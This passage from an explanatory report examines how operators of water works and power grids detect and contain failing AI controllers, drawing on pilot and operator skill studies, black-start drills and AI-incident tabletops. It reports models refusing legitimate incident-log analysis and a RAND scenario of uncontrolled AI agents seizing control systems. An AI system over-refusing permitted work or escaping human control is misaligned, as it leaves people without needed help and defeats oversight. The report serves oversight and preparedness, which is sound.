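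An AI agent could read the logs, compare the sensors and suggest a cause before an on-call engineer has left home. The Hugging Face intrusion is a strong argument for using one. On its busiest day the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, an average of more than five a minute over 24 hours. Hugging Face used AI to analyse over 17,000 recorded events and reports that this took hours instead of days. An agent is also available at any hour, and during a common-cause failure a utility can run many copies of it, while the number of human specialists stays the same.

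In the same case, Hugging Face's staff first gave the logs to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The staff switched to an open model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to test such a model before an incident. A utility that relied on a hosted model would also risk losing it in the same cloud outage that disabled the plant's AI.

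Shared faults are harder to see in advance. Suppose an AI responder misses 5 in 100 failures of a plant's AI controller when the two systems have nothing in common. If both are built on the same model, they may share a blind spot that accounts for, say, 30 of the 100 failures. The responder then misses those 30 and 5 percent of the other 70, or about 34. A test that avoided the blind spot would still show a miss rate of about 5 percent. Using a different supplier's model would reduce the overlap but not remove it.

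An AI responder that can act is another AI system that can fail. At the hypothetical water works, removing the controller's permission causes little enough disruption to be justified on weak evidence, but a full shutdown requires stronger evidence. An AI responder could reasonably have the authority to remove that permission, provided a conventional controller takes over with a safe dose and the shift team gets an immediate message. Humans should still decide whether to shut down the plant, unless a simple automatic limit has already triggered a shutdown.

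The AI responder would work under the shift leader, with a written list of permitted actions and its own entry in the log. It should have no access to the protective systems or to the switch that disconnects it. Otherwise, the shift team might have to contain two AI systems during the same emergency, with no more people than it had for one.

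## Training, drills and what they have shown

Every plan for responding to a failed AI system assumes that people can still do the work the system normally does. Their ability to do it depends largely on how recently they practised and how closely the practice resembled a real failure.

### How manual skill fades

People who practise a movement, such as steering, until it is automatic retain it well, but their ability to remember the next step in a procedure, keep track of progress and recognise an unusual fault fades within months. A meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998), which pooled 189 results from 53 publications, also found that people retained physical tasks better than mental ones. After more than a year without practice, the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had done just after training.

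The case of people who operate automated equipment is less clear, because they work every day but mostly practise supervising. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects airline pilots. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away the automation piece by piece.

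The pilots' hand-flying was slightly rusty but mostly sound, although only two of the 16 ever practised without both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers scored. Most pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

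The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading display is wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
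| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but most still let the first and third develop into a problem. Half set off the stall warning at least four times before they had the airspeed fault under control, and one set it off 13 times. A plant that measures only how quickly its operators notice a failure could therefore get good results from a team that then handles the failure badly.

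About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep the skill better. The experiment had 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they grew used to automation, so it is also unclear whether they had forgotten skills or some of them had never had them.

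Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

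Comparable measurements of grid or water operators are very scarce. At a water works, the first skills to fade would probably be choosing the dose from a table, keeping track of what has already changed and judging whether a sensor is right, because these are closer to the tasks that the pilots did badly. Turning a dosing dial is easy to remember.

### What training changes

Casner's earlier experiment with surprised pilots showed that practice helps most with the failures people have practised. Geven, one of the researchers, said that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its different forms, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Standard drills don't teach this because everyone knows which emergency is coming.

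Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable training works better. They gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten pilots knew each failure in advance and practiced it several times. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures, varied their timing and the wind, and often did not say what would go wrong. Each pilot then faced both failures on one flight, without warning. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten.

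The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify failures during training, so an instructor who judged the methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have preferred the worse one. The benefit also did not clearly extend to a different surprise, a false airspeed reading. The pilots with varied practice identified it in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test came directly after the practice, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

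This suggests varying how the AI fails when training staff at an AI-operated plant. The AI could freeze, drift or act on readings from a faulty sensor, at different hours and in different weather. But practice with wrong doses may not help a team much if an attacker falsifies what its screens show.

#### Requalification of nuclear crews

The nuclear industry has the most demanding routine for maintaining skills. American reactor operators go through a requalification programme that restarts at least every two years. They take an operating test every year, partly on a simulator, and a written examination once per programme. To keep an active licence, they must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, such as five 12-hour shifts. Plants typically send each crew to training about one week in six. If the hypothetical water utility with 22 operators did the same, training would take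 up the equivalent of nearly four operators' working time.

Even well-practised crews slow down when a fault looks unfamiliar. The International HRA Empirical Study, a comparison of methods for predicting operator errors, had 14 licensed crews deal with a broken tube in a steam generator at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. In the familiar version, 13 of the 14 crews isolated the damaged generator within 20 minutes. In the harder version, a second break occurred at the same time and the usual radiation readings did not show the leak. Only seven crews isolated the generator within 25 minutes. All of the crews had procedures for the accident, and the difficulty was in recognising it.

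### What each kind of exercise can measure

A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room and uses a computer model of the plant to respond to every switch in real time. A live test uses the real equipment. In a tabletop exercise, people meet to talk through what they would do.

| Exercise | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scope simulator | How quickly and how well a crew responds | Faults missing from the plant model; driving, climbing and stiff valves |
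| Live test | Whether a generator starts, a valve closes or a radio works | The most dangerous conditions, because the test must not cause harm |
| Tabletop | Who decides, who calls whom, and what authority or information is missing | Whether anyone could carry out the decisions in time |

Organisers often combine different types of exercise. A utility might use a tabletop exercise to settle who may disconnect an AI system, a live test to check that the disconnect switch works, and a simulator to find out whether the shift team uses it in time.

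### Practising a black start

Grid operators rarely restart a dead grid, so they rely on drills and tests for this more than for almost any other task. These exercises cover conventional systems. PJM, the grid operator for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., ran a simulator drill on 13 and 14 May 2026 in which its whole area had lost power. About 250 people took part each day, including staff from power stations and local grid companies.

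*2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary* (Thomas, 2026) reports good communication and minor corrections to some companies' plans. A few companies had trouble with their own simulators. Participants liked practising alternative routes for carrying power from the first station to the next. They rated the drill 4.3 out of 5, which is evidence that they found it useful. The summary gives little indication of how quickly they could restore a real grid, because it does not include the time they took to restore the simulated one.

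Live tests can reveal faults that a simulator would not contain. Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* reports that utilities used what they learned from such tests to correct their restoration plans and the computer models used in their drills. Without the corrections to the models, the drills would have trained people on a grid that behaves differently from their own.

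Many tests are easier than a real emergency. During a winter storm in December 2022, more than 150 American generating units that were supposed to be available for a black start suffered outages, according to *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Most operators of dual-fuel units tested them on the main fuel, and only a few had tried starting them on the backup. At least one unit cannot start on its backup fuel, so it could not start if a storm cut off its gas.

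NERC also found no indication that simulator training included extreme cold. Most substations have batteries designed to run their controls for about eight hours, and cold can weaken the batteries, but restoring Spain's transmission grid took nearly 16 hours in mild weather. Crews who practise for a few hours with simulated batteries that never run down will not learn what to do when a substation stops responding to commands. PJM is now considering alternating its training between spring and winter conditions.

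Several attempts to build electrical islands failed while Spain was restoring power after the April 2025 blackout. The expert panel that investigated the blackout recommends mandatory, realistic tests of black start and of running an island at least every three years, Power Magazine reports. It wants the tests to include particular loads, such as pumps or batteries. It also recommends that transmission companies, distribution companies and large grid users train together at least every three years on tasks such as deciding who controls an island's frequency and reconnecting two islands. The recommendations are not binding.

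Three years is a long time for control-room staff to go between joint exercises. If 10 percent of them leave each year and newcomers replace them, about 27 percent of the staff will never have taken part in an exercise by the time of the next one. The others may have forgotten some of what they learned. Shorter simulator sessions between the joint exercises could make up for much of this.

#### Black start while an attacker interferes

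The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) practised black start under cyberattack in its RADICS programme, which ended in 2020. The programme aimed to let engineers restore power within a week of an attack that had overwhelmed a utility's own recovery plans. In a November 2018 exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island, utility crews and security researchers had to bring power to an important building on a grid that, in the exercise's scenario, had been without power for weeks. They worked with real substation equipment while a team playing the attackers interfered and undid part of their work.

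The programme developed sensors and an emergency network that do not depend on the utility's own computers, because an attacker can falsify what those computers display. Crews responding to a failed AI controller may also need independent sensors and communications if they and the controller get their data through the same system. But a few exercises with specialists on one island can't show how an ordinary utility would perform.

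### GridEx and the AI tabletops

GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre runs every two years, is the largest exercise of this kind in North America. Organisations spend two days responding from their own sites to a simulated cyber and physical attack, and executives and officials then hold a tabletop exercise. The 2023 exercise drew more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. The American Public Power Association (2025) reported that more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, an increase of 48 percent.

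The 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). One finding was that utilities hesitate to stop drones in flight because American rules treat them like any other aircraft, with very few exceptions, Utility Dive reported. The 2021 exercise, which included telecommunications companies, highlighted the need to know the minimum communications each location requires before crews can restore power there, according to an earlier Utility Dive report.

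Both findings are useful. They concern coordination between organisations, which GridEx tests best, and timing a single control room would not have revealed them. An exercise for AI failures could use the same format to find out whether 50 utilities with the same supplier all expect help from the same engineers.

The US government has also held tabletop exercises on AI incidents. In June 2024, CISA ran a four-hour exercise with more than 50 specialists from government and companies. It ran a second that September, and in January 2025 it published a voluntary playbook on how companies and the government can share information about AI security incidents. The playbook covers coordination between organisations more than the work of a shift team.

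RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and had taken over control systems, including those for water and power.

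The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI, so they gave high priority to finding the source quickly. Hugging Face's staff, by contrast, contained the July 2026 intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Engineers usually don't need to know the attacker's identity to cut off access, but a president does need it to choose whether to retaliate.

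Participants also asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. They believed the United States lacked such a plan. Smith and colleagues see the exercises as a way to identify questions and needs, and they want many more runs before judging which policies work best. The scenario specified how far the AI agents had spread, so the participants' pessimism about stopping them does not show how likely such a crisis is.

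### Why success in a drill can mislead

Participants usually know they are in a drill. PJM checked everyone's telephone numbers the day before its exercise, so the drill could not reveal a number that had been wrong for months. A crew that expects a failure also watches its screens more closely than it would on an ordinary night shift.

Drill organisers can include only failures that they have thought of and that their simulator can reproduce. Companies in the PJM drill supplied some of the events, which helps them check their own plans, but they are unlikely to propose a failure that they have overlooked. Organisers also decide how to measure success. If they record only attendance and satisfaction, a crew can get a good result even if its response would have come an hour too late.

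Unannounced tests would remove some of the advantage of advance notice. After the 2022 storm, the official inquiry recommended a study of whether unscheduled or unannounced tests of black-start units, like those used in Texas, would improve reliability in extreme cold. These tests check whether a unit is ready on an arbitrary day, but planners still have to ensure that a failed start would harm nobody.

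None of the exercises above timed an ordinary shift team responding to an AI controller that had started to fail but still appeared to work. The closest precedent is probably Casner's experiment, in which researchers secretly disabled the warnings and then gave pilots false instrument readings.

### A timed drill against a failing AI controller

A waterworks could run such a drill on a simulator of its own control room, connected to a copy of the AI system it uses, so that no wrong chemical doses enter real drinking water. Operators would agree beforehand that some of their routine simulator sessions during the year may contain an AI failure, but would not be told which ones. Most sessions would contain none, so that a team has no reason to expect trouble.

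At a moment chosen at random, the organisers would switch the AI system to wrong outputs. Its screens would keep working and the doses would stay within the normal range. Nobody would prompt the team. The organisers would then record:

- **Time to notice:** from the first wrong output until somebody says or logs that something is wrong.
- **Time to take over:** from the first wrong output until the AI system can no longer send commands.
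- **Time to stabilise:** from the first wrong output until the dose is right and the underdosed water is out of harm's way. Both then have to stay so for another half an hour, which confirms the result but is not part of the recorded time.

The team's deadline comes from the plant model. At the hypothetical water works, underdosed water reaches the filters two hours after the first wrong dose, so the team succeeds if it has diverted or treated that water by then.

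| Team | Notices | Takes over | Stabilises | Result against the 120-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 95 minutes | In time |
| B | 85 minutes | 88 minutes | 150 minutes | Too late |
| C | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 145 minutes | Too late |
| D | Never | Never | Never | Failure |

Team B took over within three minutes of noticing, so it needs a better alarm. Team C noticed early but spent an hour arguing about whether a sensor was at fault, so it needs a rule for removing the AI's permission before anyone knows the cause. Team D has to stay in the results, because leaving it out, as many driving studies do with people who never respond, would raise the success rate from one in four to one in three.

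In some sessions, the water should be muddy and the AI system's unusual doses should be correct. Otherwise, teams would do best in the drill by switching off the system at the first odd reading, which could do harm in a real storm. The organisers would also count how often teams took over needlessly.

A single works has too few teams to prove much. If every one of n independent teams succeeds, the true failure rate could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as

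p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every team in a drill handles the AI failure successfully, the true proportion of teams that would not could still be, at 95 percent confidence, as high as 39 percent with six teams, about 10 percent with 30 and about 5 percent with 60. Utilities that run the same AI system would therefore have to pool their results, as they would for a time-reliability curve. Running the same six teams ten times each would not substitute for this, because after the first AI failure they would know what to look for.

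The main practical obstacle is that few water works have a simulator. A cheaper exercise could replay recorded plant data on ordinary screens with false doses mixed in. It would measure how long teams take to notice and what they decide, but not how well they stabilize the plant, because recorded data does not change when the team adjusts the dose. To test that, the works could revoke the real AI system's control permission on a quiet day, without telling the shift team in advance, and have the team run the plant by manual fallback. A conventional controller would have to stand ready, with a supervisor who can stop the test.
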